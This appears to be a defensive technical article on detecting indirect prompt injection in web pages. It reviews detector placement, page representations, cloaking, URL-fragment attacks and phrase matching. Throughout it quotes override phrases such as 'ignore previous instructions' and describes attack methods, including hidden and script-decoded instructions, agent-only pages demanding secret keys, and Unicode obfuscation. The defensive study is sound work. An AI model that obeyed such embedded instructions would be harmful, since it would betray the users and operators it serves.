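# Detecting indirect prompt injection in web pages by judging intent, visibility and behaviour

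## How web pages give instructions to AI systems, and where detectors sit

Indirect prompt injection is text in outside content, such as a web page, that works as an instruction to an AI system reading it, even though the user didn't request it. The systems at risk run on large language models (LLMs), which take text, and often images, as input and produce text or actions. Some of these systems only answer questions about a page. Others, called web agents, read web pages as part of a task and may click, fill in forms, make payments or call other tools. A detector has to find the injected text before the system follows it, or at least before the system's response causes damage.

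In an ordinary case, a user opens a long review of coffee grinders and asks the browser's assistant to summarise it. The assistant's software collects the page's text, puts it after the user's request and passes both to the model. Near the bottom of the page, the site's owner has written in white text on a white background that any AI summarising the page must name one particular grinder as the best. If the model follows this instruction, the summary will contain an advertisement that the user has no reason to suspect.

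Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on a product already in use, the Microsoft Edge sidebar in which Bing Chat could read the open page. Instructions on the page influenced the model even when the user could not see them. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes another standard example, from hiring. The employer's software gives the model a trusted prompt asking for a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, followed by untrusted data, the candidate's CV. The CV ends with a sentence telling the model to forget its instructions and report that this candidate is the best fit. Placing the prompt and the CV in separate parts of the input does not prevent the model from following that sentence instead of the employer's prompt.

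### One stream of text

This is because an LLM receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). It continues that sequence by predicting the next token.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web form, and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The site fixes the command first and sends the contents of the field separately, so the database engine can never interpret them as a command. An LLM has no such separate slot for the contents of a web page. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that prompt injection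 may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

Developers use special tokens to mark where the user's turn begins and where the output of a tool, such as a fetched web page, begins. Training teaches the model to treat tool output as information and not to follow instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether models' internal activations reflect these roles. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations which marker surrounded the text. Because the passages were the same under every marker, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tested the probe on text written the way users write but placed inside tool markers, as an injected sentence on a web page would be. If the markers determined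 how the models represented text, the probe should have assigned this text to the tool role almost every time. In the four models they compared, it gave that role a probability of between 9 and 20 per cent, and the models represented the text mostly as a user's, in line with its style.

The probe's reading also correlated with behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. This strong association does not mean that injections usually work. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, agents summarised a web page containing a plain hidden command. The command succeeded in at most 2 per cent of runs on every model except the small gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26 per cent. Ye and colleagues suspect that current models resist because they have memorised what familiar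 attacks look like. If so, their resistance will be weakest against new wordings.

Better markers and better training help a little. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews training that teaches models to rank their sources by authority, and finds that it reduces the risk without eliminating it, though most of the tests used models on their own rather than deployed agents. Delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but create no hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also says the problem cannot be solved once and then left alone, even though Google has an interest in calling it solved.

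Two responses remain: a developer can limit what the system can do, whatever it reads, or someone can inspect the page. David C puts limits first, and favours letting an LLM that processes a stranger's text keep only the privileges one would give the stranger. Inspection is the weaker guarantee because a detector can miss things, but an assistant that never acts on what it reads on the web is of little use.

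### Direct and indirect

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, such as someone trying to get a chatbot to break its rules. The provider has the message and can close the attacker's account. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the AI system and instead leaves text where the system may read it. The user is innocent and often the victim, although the victim may also be whoever runs the system, as in the hiring example. Some cases fall in between, such as a trick Greshake and colleagues mention in which a user copies a snippet containing the attacker's prompt from the attacker's site and pastes it into ChatGPT.

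This difference matters a good deal for detection because the suspicious sentence in an indirect injection arrives among thousands of harmless words, from an author with whom the provider has no relationship. The harm it can do depends more on what the AI system reading it can do than on the sentence itself. In Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (April 2026), researchers at the security company Forcepoint said that a browser assistant that can only summarise is a low risk, while one that can send emails, run commands or make payments is a valuable target.

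### Three places to look

A detector can be a crawler that examines pages in advance, a network filter that examines them on their way to the reader, or a tool inside the browser that examines them when they are read.

A crawler fetches pages with no user waiting, but the number of pages limits how long it can spend on each. In a study published in April 2026, Google's threat-intelligence researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages each. They searched for known phrases, had the company's Gemini model judge the intent of the matches, and had people check the results. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) went through 1.2 billion web addresses in about four weeks with 50 parallel workers, or roughly ten pages a second for each worker. They considered detectors based on machine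 learning but rejected them as too expensive at that scale, so they matched phrases and examined only the matching pages carefully.

A crawler also receives only what a site serves it at the time of the visit, and the page can change an hour later. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that forbid crawling, which leaves out most social media. A site can also recognise the crawler and send it a clean version of a page, a practice known as cloaking. The crawler has no information about any user's task and cannot stop an attack as it happens, so it is best suited to producing a list of addresses that carry injections for other tools to act on.

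Network filters sit between the user or agent and the site, usually on a company's own equipment, and inspect the traffic. They check the response that the user or agent is about to receive, so a site cannot evade them by serving crawlers a clean version. Nearly all web traffic now travels encrypted over HTTPS, and a filter can read it only by TLS interception, which means decrypting the traffic with a certificate that the organisation has installed on its machines and encrypting it again before passing it on. According to OAG's *Security & Content Inspection*, the documentation of an open-source proxy, the proxy relays encrypted traffic without reading it unless an administrator switches interception on, and even then it matches patterns and does not analyse meaning.

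A filter also has to work quickly, because somebody is waiting for the page. Palo Alto Networks' data sheet *Advanced URL Filtering* claims protection from new web attacks in less than 100 milliseconds, but this is a seller's figure for web threats in general, mainly phishing, and doesn't measure how well a filter finds prompt injections in that time. The vendor of Stronghold, a proxy for AI agents, explains in *Why Network-Level Scanning* that the operating system diverts all of the agent's web traffic through the proxy, which fetches the content, scans it and returns one of three verdicts: allow, warn or block. Because the agent never calls the proxy, an injection cannot persuade it to skip the scan, as it might with a scanner that the agent has to invoke itself. The drawback is that a filter scans code in transit rather than the page that a browser will build from it, and text that a script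 assembles on the user's machine may never cross the network in readable form.

That last problem largely goes away inside the browser, where a tool can examine the rendered page, which is what a person sees after the browser applies styles and scripts. The tool can also have access to the user's request and the agent's next action, which detectors in the other two positions lack unless somebody passes them along. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes such an arrangement for Google's browser. While the agent is active, a classifier checks every page the agent sees. It runs in parallel with the model that plans the next step, so the check need not add its full running time to the wait. If it classifies the page as a deliberate attempt to steer the model away from the user's goal, Chrome prevents the action. Parker concedes that the classifier cannot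 flag everything.

The browser also has the widest choice of responses. It can warn the user, ask for confirmation before a payment, or withhold text from the model. Chrome's design, for example, withholds embedded frames from the model if they come from sites unrelated to the task. A crawler can't do this, and a network filter that cuts sentences out of a page in transit may break the page.

A crawler saves computation on pages that many people read, because it analyses a page once for all of them. A network filter or a browser tool must repeat the analysis at each visit unless it stores the earlier verdict, which goes out of date when the page changes. But the browser tool uses no computation on the many pages that no agent ever opens. A sensible defence would use the crawler's list for known cases and keep the more compute-intensive model for pages that nobody has examined yet.

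### The Unit 42 proposal

Unit 42, the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, named the same three positions in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) and argued that detectors in any of them must go beyond simple pattern matching, which searches for listed phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It proposed three additions. Intent analysis judges whom a text is addressed to, what instructions it contains and what would happen if a system followed them. Visibility assessment tests whether a person looking at the rendered page can see the text. Correlation across telemetry links the records that systems produce as they run, such as crawl results, network logs, browser events and an agent's tool calls. For example, a strange sentence on a page is more suspicious if an agent that read it then opened a payment site.

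The article itself is a good reason to make the first addition. It opens with a directive for AI agents to treat the content as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses. This directive is AI-directed text, which means any text on a page addressed to AI systems, whether harmful, protective or helpful. A phrase matcher would very likely flag the page for the attack phrases it discusses, and also for the directive if the matcher's list covers text addressed to AI agents.

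The rest calls for caution, partly because Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the claim that detectors need more layers. It sells a network filter and a browser for businesses, and the article recommends both by name. That does not make the proposal wrong, but the evidence in the article is also thin. Unit 42 reports that 28.6 per cent of the attacker intents in its telemetry were attempts to make an AI produce irrelevant output, but it gives no total, so the figure could represent 6 cases out of 21 or 6,000 out of 21,000. It also gives no error rate for the detector that found these cases, and no test in which a detector with the three additions does better than one without them. The proposal is a plausible programme of work, but each part needs its own evidence.

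### Four measures of error

An example with invented numbers is the easiest way to show what that evidence should look like. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 pages and we know the correct label for each.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with a real injection | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless pages | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real injections that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real injections, here 80 out of 179, or about 45 per cent. The base rate is the share of scanned items that are real injections, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1 per cent.

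The false positive rate and precision are different measures, though people often confuse them. The detector in the table wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless pages, yet most of its alarms are false because harmless pages outnumber pages containing injections by 99 to 1. Precision falls further as the base rate falls, even if the detector stays the same, and on the open web the base rate is far below 1 per cent.

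Precision is the easiest of the four to measure, since it requires checking only the pages that the detector flagged. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 phrase matches in their Common Crawl data and, after review, accepted 12,075 as real injections, so the phrase list alone had a precision of 43 per cent. They could not calculate its recall because they did not review anything the list had failed to match. Measuring recall would require reading a random sample of the unmatched pages, and injections are so rare that the sample would have to be very large to contain even one.

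## Capturing the page as the AI system will read it

One web address yields several different texts, depending on which program requests the page, when it does so and how it processes the reply. Precision and recall depend on labelling each page as either containing an injection or not, but an injection can be present in one of these texts and absent from another. A detector can judge only the text it has captured, so it may clear a page that is dangerous to some AI system, or flag words that no AI system would have received.

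Even large AI companies' services can read different text from the same page. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages containing unguessable codes on their own servers and asked the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report the codes. In one test they served exactly the same short document under five file-type labels. OpenAI's service downloaded it every time but used it under only two of the labels, while the other two services used it under all five. On pages of a megabyte or more, xAI's service returned only the codes in the first half megabyte, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's returned every code up to the largest size tested, two megabytes. An instruction near the end of such a page would therefore reach two of the three services, and a detector that shortens its input to save time could miss it.

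### What each representation keeps

A page representation is the form in which a page reaches a model. The fullest is the raw response, everything the server sends back for the address. It starts with headers, which the browser uses but doesn't display, followed by the body, which is usually the page's HTML source code. HTML contains the words a visitor reads and a good deal that the visitor never sees. It can include comments that programmers leave for one another and metadata tags that supply the description in a link preview. Tags can also have attributes, which are extra values such as the alt text that describes an image to blind visitors. Many pages also include JSON-LD, a block of structured facts for search engines, such as a product's price, inside a script tag.

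Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were in these unseen parts. Of their 15,387 confirmed cases, 7,887 were in headers, nearly all of them non-standard ones such as X-AI and X-LLM. Another 1,996 were in structured data, mainly JSON-LD, 675 were in comments, and 221 were in metadata. The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary HTML elements.

A program produces plain text by stripping out the tags and keeping the words between them. This discards headers, comments, metadata and attributes, and usually the contents of script tags, including JSON-LD. The program keeps text that the page's style rules hide from visitors, because it never applies those rules.

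A structured snapshot lists the rendered page's headings, links, buttons and text with their roles, much as a screen reader would present them. A screenshot of the rendered page is the only one of these representations that includes words drawn inside an image. The table gives the usual outcome for each representation, though tools differ in detail.

| Where the instruction is | Raw response | HTML | Plain text | Snapshot | Screenshot |
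|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response header | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Comment, metadata tag or JSON-LD | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alt text of an image | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Element that style rules remove from display | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| White text on a white background | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Words inside a picture | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Text that a script adds after loading | Only as code | Only as code | No | Yes | If visible |

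*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of what plain-text extraction lets through. In September 2026 Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections containing six instructions for AI assistants, and asked his own AI system about the bins. The instructions were in a comment, an image's alt text, an element removed from display, white text on a white background, an element a single pixel in size and a visible note. The comment and the alt text never reached a model, but the other four instructions arrived as ordinary text alongside the collection days.

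Saxton asked his question by three routes, one of which used an agent that could run commands and send email. Each time the model answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted and followed none of them. This was one page on one person's home system, so it is weak evidence of how often models resist, but it is better evidence about extraction because the result follows directly from how an extractor works. A detector scanning the HTML of Saxton's page would have found six instructions, two of which posed no danger to his system. If it had scanned the extracted text instead, it would have found only the four that reached the model, but it could not have told that three of them were invisible to a person.

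Many injections on the open web may be just as harmless to systems that work from extracted text. Chen and colleagues also planted codes in JSON-LD, and none of the three services repeated one. They infer that the services remove script tags before the page reaches the model, although they could observe only the answers. An injection in JSON-LD would not affect such a service, but it might still reach a custom agent whose developer passes the whole HTML to the model. A detector's operator therefore needs to know which representation the protected system uses. The HTML is also worth keeping because it shows how the page's author placed the text.

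### How representation changes obedience

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the representation also affects what models do. They chose one page for each distinct wording in their collection and drew 100 of these pages at random. They then asked 13 models to summarise each page, giving it to each model in four representations: plain text, HTML, raw response and structured snapshot. For all 5,200 outputs, the researchers checked by hand whether the model had followed the injected instruction and whether it had pointed out the injection.

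| Representation | Runs in which the model obeyed | Runs that ended in an error | Obeyed, leaving out errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher figure for plain text to the loss of structure. HTML includes the style rule that hides a sentence or the comment marks around it, and a model can use these cues to identify the sentence as suspicious. Extraction removes the cues, so the sentence reads like any other part of the page. The effect was largest in the three small models, with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which followed the injected instructions in 8 per cent of plain-text runs.

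They also warn against taking the low figures for HTML and raw responses as evidence of resistance. In many runs, these long inputs exceeded what the model could accept, so it produced no usable summary. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, leaves those runs out, and the gap between plain text and the rest remains. Leaving them out can still bias the comparison, because small models obeyed most often and also failed most often. The snapshot is the safer comparison because it had few errors, and it still cut obedience by more than two thirds.

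The paper also does not report how many of the 100 injections were still present in each representation. A model can't obey an instruction in a comment if extraction has deleted the comment, so 3.9 per cent probably understates the risk from injections that do survive as plain text. The snapshot's figure may also be low partly because hidden elements were dropped, so the model never received those injections. The comparison between plain text and HTML avoids this problem, because HTML includes everything that extraction keeps. Obedience was still lower with HTML than with plain text, which fits the researchers' explanation. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a single sentence has less influence in a much longer input, and the experiment can't separate the two.

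Models seldom pointed out the injection. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, did so in 25.1 per cent of runs, the medium-sized open models in 20.7 per cent, the large ones in 13.8 per cent and the small ones in 4.8 per cent. These figures understate resistance, since a model that silently ignored an instruction counted as neither obeying nor recognising it. In six runs, a model named the injection but obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German or by returning the requested output with a warning attached, so a developer relying on the model's own warnings would not have prevented the damage.

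Plain text appeals to assistant developers because it is short and rarely causes errors. The snapshot looks like the better choice on these figures, but the experiment covered only summaries. Agents that click and make payments may behave differently.

### Text that scripts add after loading

Some text on a page appears only after a script writes it there in the browser. Unit 42 describes a scam advertisement page with 24 injection attempts, which used this method, among others, to address AI systems that review advertisements. One script stored its instructions in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, then decoded them in the browser and placed them outside the visible area. It delayed the decoding until an initial scan was likely to have finished. The same code also drew text onto a canvas, an area of the page that holds only pixels, so a system would need a screenshot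 and character recognition to read it.

Script-added text endangers only systems that run scripts. Chen and colleagues scrambled some of their codes so that only a working script could reveal them, and none of the three search services returned any of those codes. Web agents that operate a full browser run scripts, so the same page can be harmless to a search assistant and dangerous to an agent.

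The browser tool is best placed to catch this text, provided it checks the page when the agent reads it and not only when the page first loads. A network filter receives the script itself, so it can catch an instruction left in readable form, such as the one Unit 42 found in a JavaScript file, which pushed AI agents towards buying a paid subscription. If the instruction is in Base64, the filter has to decode it first.

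A crawler can capture script-added text only if it opens the page in a browser and waits. When Khodayari and colleagues checked the visibility of injections they had already found, they waited 30 seconds for each page. Waiting that long for each of the 1.2 billion addresses in their original search would have taken more than 1,100 years of browser time. A crawler can spread the work over many browsers, but it still has to select which pages to open in a browser.

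For the pages it chooses, the detector makes a second capture after the scripts have run and compares it with the HTML that the server sent. Many ordinary sites use scripts to load their main text, so added words don't prove an attack, but they show where to look for text that no earlier scan has examined. A later capture can also catch text that a script adds after a delay.

### Different pages for different visitors

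A site can also reverse the kind of cloaking that deceives crawlers, serving the injected page only to AI systems and its ordinary page to everyone else. The simplest method needs only one server rule that checks the user-agent string, a line in each request in which the visiting program names itself. The Hacker News (2025) reported a demonstration by the AI security company SPLX, whose test sites used this string to serve one page to browsers and another to the crawlers of ChatGPT and Perplexity.

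Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, tried the idea on a coding agent. His site showed human visitors programming documentation, but showed agents a page demanding that they first prove their identity with a secret key from the user's computer. He tested the site with the Cursor code editor, using one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reports that the attack succeeded in all cases. He doesn't say how many runs he did, and the site was an internal one built for the test, so the result shows little more than that the attack is possible. The case is awkward for detection because the demand was the main text of the agent's page, and a person checking the same address in an ordinary browser would have found only harmless documentation.

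Changing the user-agent string gives a crawler only a weak disguise. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents to test sites and recorded their network connections, request headers and browser characteristics. With all three kinds of information, they could tell every agent from human visitors and from the other agents. Features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to identify. A site with this information could serve its injection only to one company's agent, and a crawler that copied only that agent's user-agent string would still receive the clean page.

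The right name to copy is not always clear, either. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's services identify themselves, while xAI's requests look like those of an ordinary browser on a Mac and come from more than a thousand networks. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) planted unique markers in web pages and traced the ones that appeared in Claude's answers back to Bravebot, a third-party search crawler. A test request under Claude's name would then miss anything the site served only to Bravebot.

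Cloaking does not work against a tool in the agent's own browser or a network filter that decrypts the traffic, because both examine the page the agent receives. Neither helps when an assistant fetches pages from its vendor's servers, because those pages never cross the user's network. Only the vendor can then inspect the text before the model reads it.

Zychlinski recommends crawlers that request a page once as an ordinary browser and again while imitating an agent, then compare the results. Sites also vary their pages for harmless reasons, such as the visitor's country, the time of day or the advertisement being shown. Capturing the page twice under the same identity would give some idea of this variation, so that the detector can focus on text that appears only when the visitor looks like an agent.

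Even a capture that perfectly imitates the AI system's request may differ from what the system reads, because the system may be using an older stored copy. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services all reuse stored copies and share them between customers. After a page changed, OpenAI's service could give outdated answers for about half an hour, and the other two for a day or more. A site could therefore show an injection briefly and then remove it, and the stored copy could still affect answers to other customers while every new capture from outside showed a harmless page. Chen and colleagues measured the reuse with harmless codes and did not test an attack of this kind. As a precaution, the vendor could scan the stored copy itself, and scan it again when its detector improves.

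### Instructions after the # in an address

An injection can also reach the model without being on the page. A web address may end in a # followed by more text, called the fragment. Browsers normally use it to jump to a section of the page, and they don't send it to the server. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025), published by the security company Cato Networks, showed that some browser assistants passed the whole address, including the fragment, to the model. An attacker could take the genuine address of a bank, add an instruction after the # and send the link to a victim. The bank's page would be unchanged, and the bank's server would have no record of the instruction.

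Simonovich tested the technique on demonstration sites with Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome. It could make all three add false information or an attacker's link to their answers. It could also make Comet, which can act for the user, send account details from the page to an attacker's address in the background. The same prompts failed in Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas. Microsoft reported a fix in October 2025, and Perplexity applied its final fix in November. Google classed the behaviour as intended and of low severity, and had not changed it when Simonovich published on 25 November.

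A crawler will find nothing wrong with the bank's page, however often it visits. A network filter also misses the fragment, even if it decrypts the traffic, because the browser leaves the fragment out of its request for the page. Either might still find the full link in the web page or message where the attacker placed it. Some legitimate links use long fragments to jump to a quoted sentence, so a long fragment is not suspicious in itself.

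The browser has both the complete address and the text that the assistant is about to pass to the model. Here it helps to copy the model's full input, including the address, just before the model receives it. A second capture of the page would add nothing. A developer could also remove the fragment from the address before adding the address to that input. This would close this route without any detector, but the assistant would no longer know which section the user had opened.

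## Searching for known phrases, and what this misses

Once a detector has captured a page's text, the check that takes the least computation is a search for phrases that injections often contain. Khodayari and colleagues ran the largest published search of this kind. It covered 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They started from familiar wordings such as "ignore previous instructions" and varied the verb and the object, for example changing "ignore" to "disregard" or "instructions" to "rules", until they had 3,963 phrases.

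Even a very short list of phrases can find real injections. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten that Forcepoint found on live sites, using a search in which four phrases triggered the alerts. Two were versions of "ignore previous instructions", and the other two began "if you are" and went on to name an LLM. However, these ten finds don't show how many more injections a longer list would have found.

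### Thousands of phrases in one pass

Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases using the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for every phrase in one pass through a page instead of starting again for each phrase. Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published it in 1975, after Corasick had written a program that searched government tapes for keywords. Her program became so slow with long lists that one user reached the $600 limit on computer time before the search finished, whereas the same search cost $25 with the new algorithm.

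The algorithm begins by arranging the phrases in a tree, in which phrases that start alike share a branch. Suppose the list contains only three:

- ignore all previous instructions
- ignore all rules
- all previous rules

A real matcher works letter by letter, but the same method is easier to follow word by word. One branch starts with "ignore" and continues to "all", where it splits into "previous instructions" and "rules". Another goes from "all" through "previous" to "rules".

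The program then adds fallback links for use when the next word doesn't continue a match. Each position in the tree represents the words matched so far, and its link leads to the longest ending of those words that also begins a phrase on the list. For example, the link from "ignore all previous" leads to "all previous", because the third phrase begins with those words. The program works out all the links before it opens any page. The table shows how it then searches the sentence "Please ignore all previous rules today".

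| Next word | Matched after this word | Step |
|---|---|---|
| please | nothing | No phrase starts with this word |
| ignore | ignore | Go down the branch |
| all | ignore all | Go down the branch |
| previous | ignore all previous | Go down the branch |
| rules | all previous rules | No branch for "rules" here, so follow the link to "all previous", go down to "rules" and report a match |
| today | nothing | No branch and no useful link, so return to the start |

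The program saved time by finding the third phrase without rereading "all previous". Following links also takes time, but the program can't follow more links than the text has words, because each new word lengthens the current match by at most one word and each link shortens it by at least one. If the program matches letters instead of words, a page of 100,000 letters needs at most about 200,000 moves, whether the list holds three phrases or 3,963. Searching the whole page separately for each of the 3,963 phrases would mean examining about 396 million letters. A longer list takes more memory and preparation, but the program prepares the tree once and can then use it on all 1.2 billion pages.

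### How many matches were real

Khodayari and colleagues combined the 27,860 matches from Common Crawl with 3,346 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan the internet for connected servers and store their responses. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches (49 per cent) as real injections. This rate is not very informative, because it combines groups of matches that they collected and checked in different ways. The table separates these groups, with some figures calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

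| Where the match was | Matches | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, response headers | 5,408 | 5,408 | 100% |
| Common Crawl, everything else | 22,452 | 6,667 | 30% |
| Censys and Shodan | 3,346 | 3,312 | 99% |
| Total | 31,206 | 15,387 | 49% |

The precision for headers is 100 per cent because Khodayari and colleagues counted every header match as real, reasoning that such phrases are very unlikely to form part of a standard web protocol. That is plausible, but trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), a blog commentary on the study, points out that test servers, research systems and copied configurations could also produce such headers. Khodayari and colleagues call the rule conservative, but counting every match as real can only raise the measured precision.

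Copied configurations may explain many of the affected hosts. The X-LLM header accounts for 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts, almost exactly one per host and half of all the hosts in the collection. A single default setting in widely used software would produce this pattern, although the paper does not identify one.

The 99 per cent figure for Censys and Shodan is almost no evidence of precision, because Khodayari and colleagues found those pages by searching for the same phrases. They also accepted the cases in headers, about three-quarters of those confirmed, without individual review.

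The researchers reviewed the Common Crawl matches outside the headers in five steps. They drew samples to find recurring kinds of harmless text, then sorted the matches into groups and labelled each group as a whole. Next they opened representative pages in a browser, prioritised text hidden from visitors, and finally checked the remaining matches one at a time. Labelling by group makes 22,452 matches manageable for a small team, but an attack copied from a security tutorial and used in earnest could end up in the tutorial's group and be labelled harmless.

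Tutorials are a common source of harmless matches. Sewani notes that people use the same phrases to detect injections as they do to explain them in blog posts, product documentation and threat reports. Google's researchers had the same problem in their scan, where most of the raw matches were harmless. Some harmless matches may have nothing to do with AI. For example, a school might use a standard injection phrase when it tells parents to disregard the previous instructions about parking. In these cases, the harmless page can contain the same words as an attack, so no improvement to the phrase list will separate them.

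Many AI systems never receive the headers, so for most operators 30 per cent is a better guide than the 43 per cent for Common Crawl as a whole. Even 30 per cent may not hold for another set of pages. According to trackr.live, all the confirmed Common Crawl cases came from 285 hosts, and a site that repeats one sentence on a thousand pages counts a thousand times. If a few large sites changed their templates, the same list's precision could rise or fall sharply.

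If an AI system receives headers, the detector should search their contents and not rely on their names. According to trackr.live, a header called X-AI-Instructions may contain an ordinary copyright licence. An attack may also be hidden in a header with a standard name.

### Why a fixed list finds so much

A list of fixed phrases works as well as it does because people reuse the same texts. To measure this reuse, Khodayari and colleagues converted each confirmed injection to lower case, removed the punctuation and replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders. They then grouped texts whose main words had an overlap above 0.75. Two injections that differ only in whether the request is for a tiger or a unicorn end up in the same group, or template.

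The 15,387 injections reduce to 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95 per cent of the cases. The most frequent template accounted for 3,504 injections on 2,722 pages, while 144 templates occurred only once. Some of this repetition is copying between sites, as with one injection that appeared on 11 domains, hidden by the same combination of tiny size and clipping. Some of it is repetition within a single site. Several of the most frequent templates occur on only one host, and the 542 injections containing demands to be cited as a source come from two hosts. The 95 per cent figure therefore shows how much of this collection a short list could cover, but it is a poor guide to how many people independently chose the same wording.

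Many injections seem to last for months. Khodayari and colleagues looked up the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of websites. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93.1 per cent already contained an injection three months earlier, and 65.8 per cent did a year earlier. These figures overstate how long injections last, because the researchers started with pages that still had one in October 2025 and so missed any removed before then. When they reloaded pages with injections in ordinary HTML elements in January 2026, the text was missing in 34 per cent of cases, though some sites may have served a different page to the automated browser. A list of infected addresses therefore needs regular checking, though a phrase list can stay useful for a year.

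Of the injections, 99 per cent are attempts to replace the model's current task. The researchers infer that defenders should detect and resist this kind of override first. The classification looks sound because a language model compared each template with a sentence describing the technique, and the researchers reviewed the labels by hand.

The search used phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions, so nearly every text it found contains such a command. The 99 per cent figure therefore reflects the choice of search phrases at least as much as it reflects the web. The template figures partly reflect that choice too, because similar phrases tend to retrieve similar texts.

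Other data suggest a different mix of attacks. According to trackr.live, Unit 42 classed 85.2 per cent of the jailbreak methods in its own records as social engineering, such as a made-up security notice or a request posing as authorised testing. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because they used different categories and one text can both impersonate an authority and tell the model to ignore its instructions. But the difference is large enough that it is unsafe to treat override phrases as the normal form of attack.

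None of this shows how many injections the phrase list missed. Khodayari and colleagues say that their total is a lower bound and that how many they missed is an open question. One way to estimate the list's recall would be to run a second detector, which uses no phrase list, on a sample of the same pages. If it found 200 real injections and the phrase list had caught 120 of them, the list's recall would be about 60 per cent. This works only if the second detector does not favour the same wordings, and a classifier trained on well-known attacks probably would.

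### Repairing disguised text

A phrase search compares characters, so an attacker can defeat it by changing the characters in ways a model can still understand. The search therefore needs to normalise the text first, converting different ways of writing the same text into one standard form.

Matching usually starts with decoding. An author can write any letter in HTML as a numeric code, and web addresses and JSON have their own codes. The matcher must decode these before it removes punctuation, because the codes contain punctuation. It may have to decode twice, since an author can encode text twice. Base64 is harder to handle because it looks like any long run of letters and digits, and many pages store harmless images in Base64. Decoding every such run takes time and yields mostly image data.

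Invisible characters can also prevent a match. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes several that have no width. Putting one in the middle of "ignore" breaks the match, although a person sees nothing unusual, and deleting it repairs the word. But a matcher should convert Unicode's tag characters into ordinary letters, because they include an invisible counterpart for each letter of the English alphabet and an author can write whole sentences in them. If the matcher deleted them, it would miss the attack, while the model might still receive it.

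The Cyrillic letter "о" looks the same as the Latin "o" but has a different Unicode number. Unicode's standard conversions turn wide or decorative versions of a Latin letter into the plain one, but they leave Cyrillic alone because it is a separate alphabet. The matcher therefore also needs a table of look-alike letters. This table would turn ordinary words on a genuine Russian page into nonsense, so it is better to search both the original and the converted copy.

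An author can also split a phrase across several HTML elements, even with one letter in each. A search of the source code then misses the phrase because tags interrupt it. Joining the text of neighbouring elements restores the phrase, but may also create phrases that nobody wrote. For example, if a heading in a guide to washing machines ends with "what to ignore" and the next paragraph begins "previous instructions from the manufacturer", a matcher that joins them will falsely report an injection.

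These repairs recover only phrases on the list, so another language needs its own list. Translating the 3,963 English phrases is not enough, because verbs and nouns in many languages change their endings, and each phrase then needs several forms. Khodayari and colleagues say their search may have missed non-English and obfuscated text, among other things.

### Wordings that are not on the list

Paraphrase is the harder problem because the author never uses the listed phrase. In one real injection from the collection, the author first tells AI systems to disregard all previous instructions, then claims, "This page is the authoritative source of information about its topic matter", and asks for the page to be cited. If the author deleted the opening sentence, the rest would still instruct an AI system to cite the page, but nothing in it would resemble a listed phrase.

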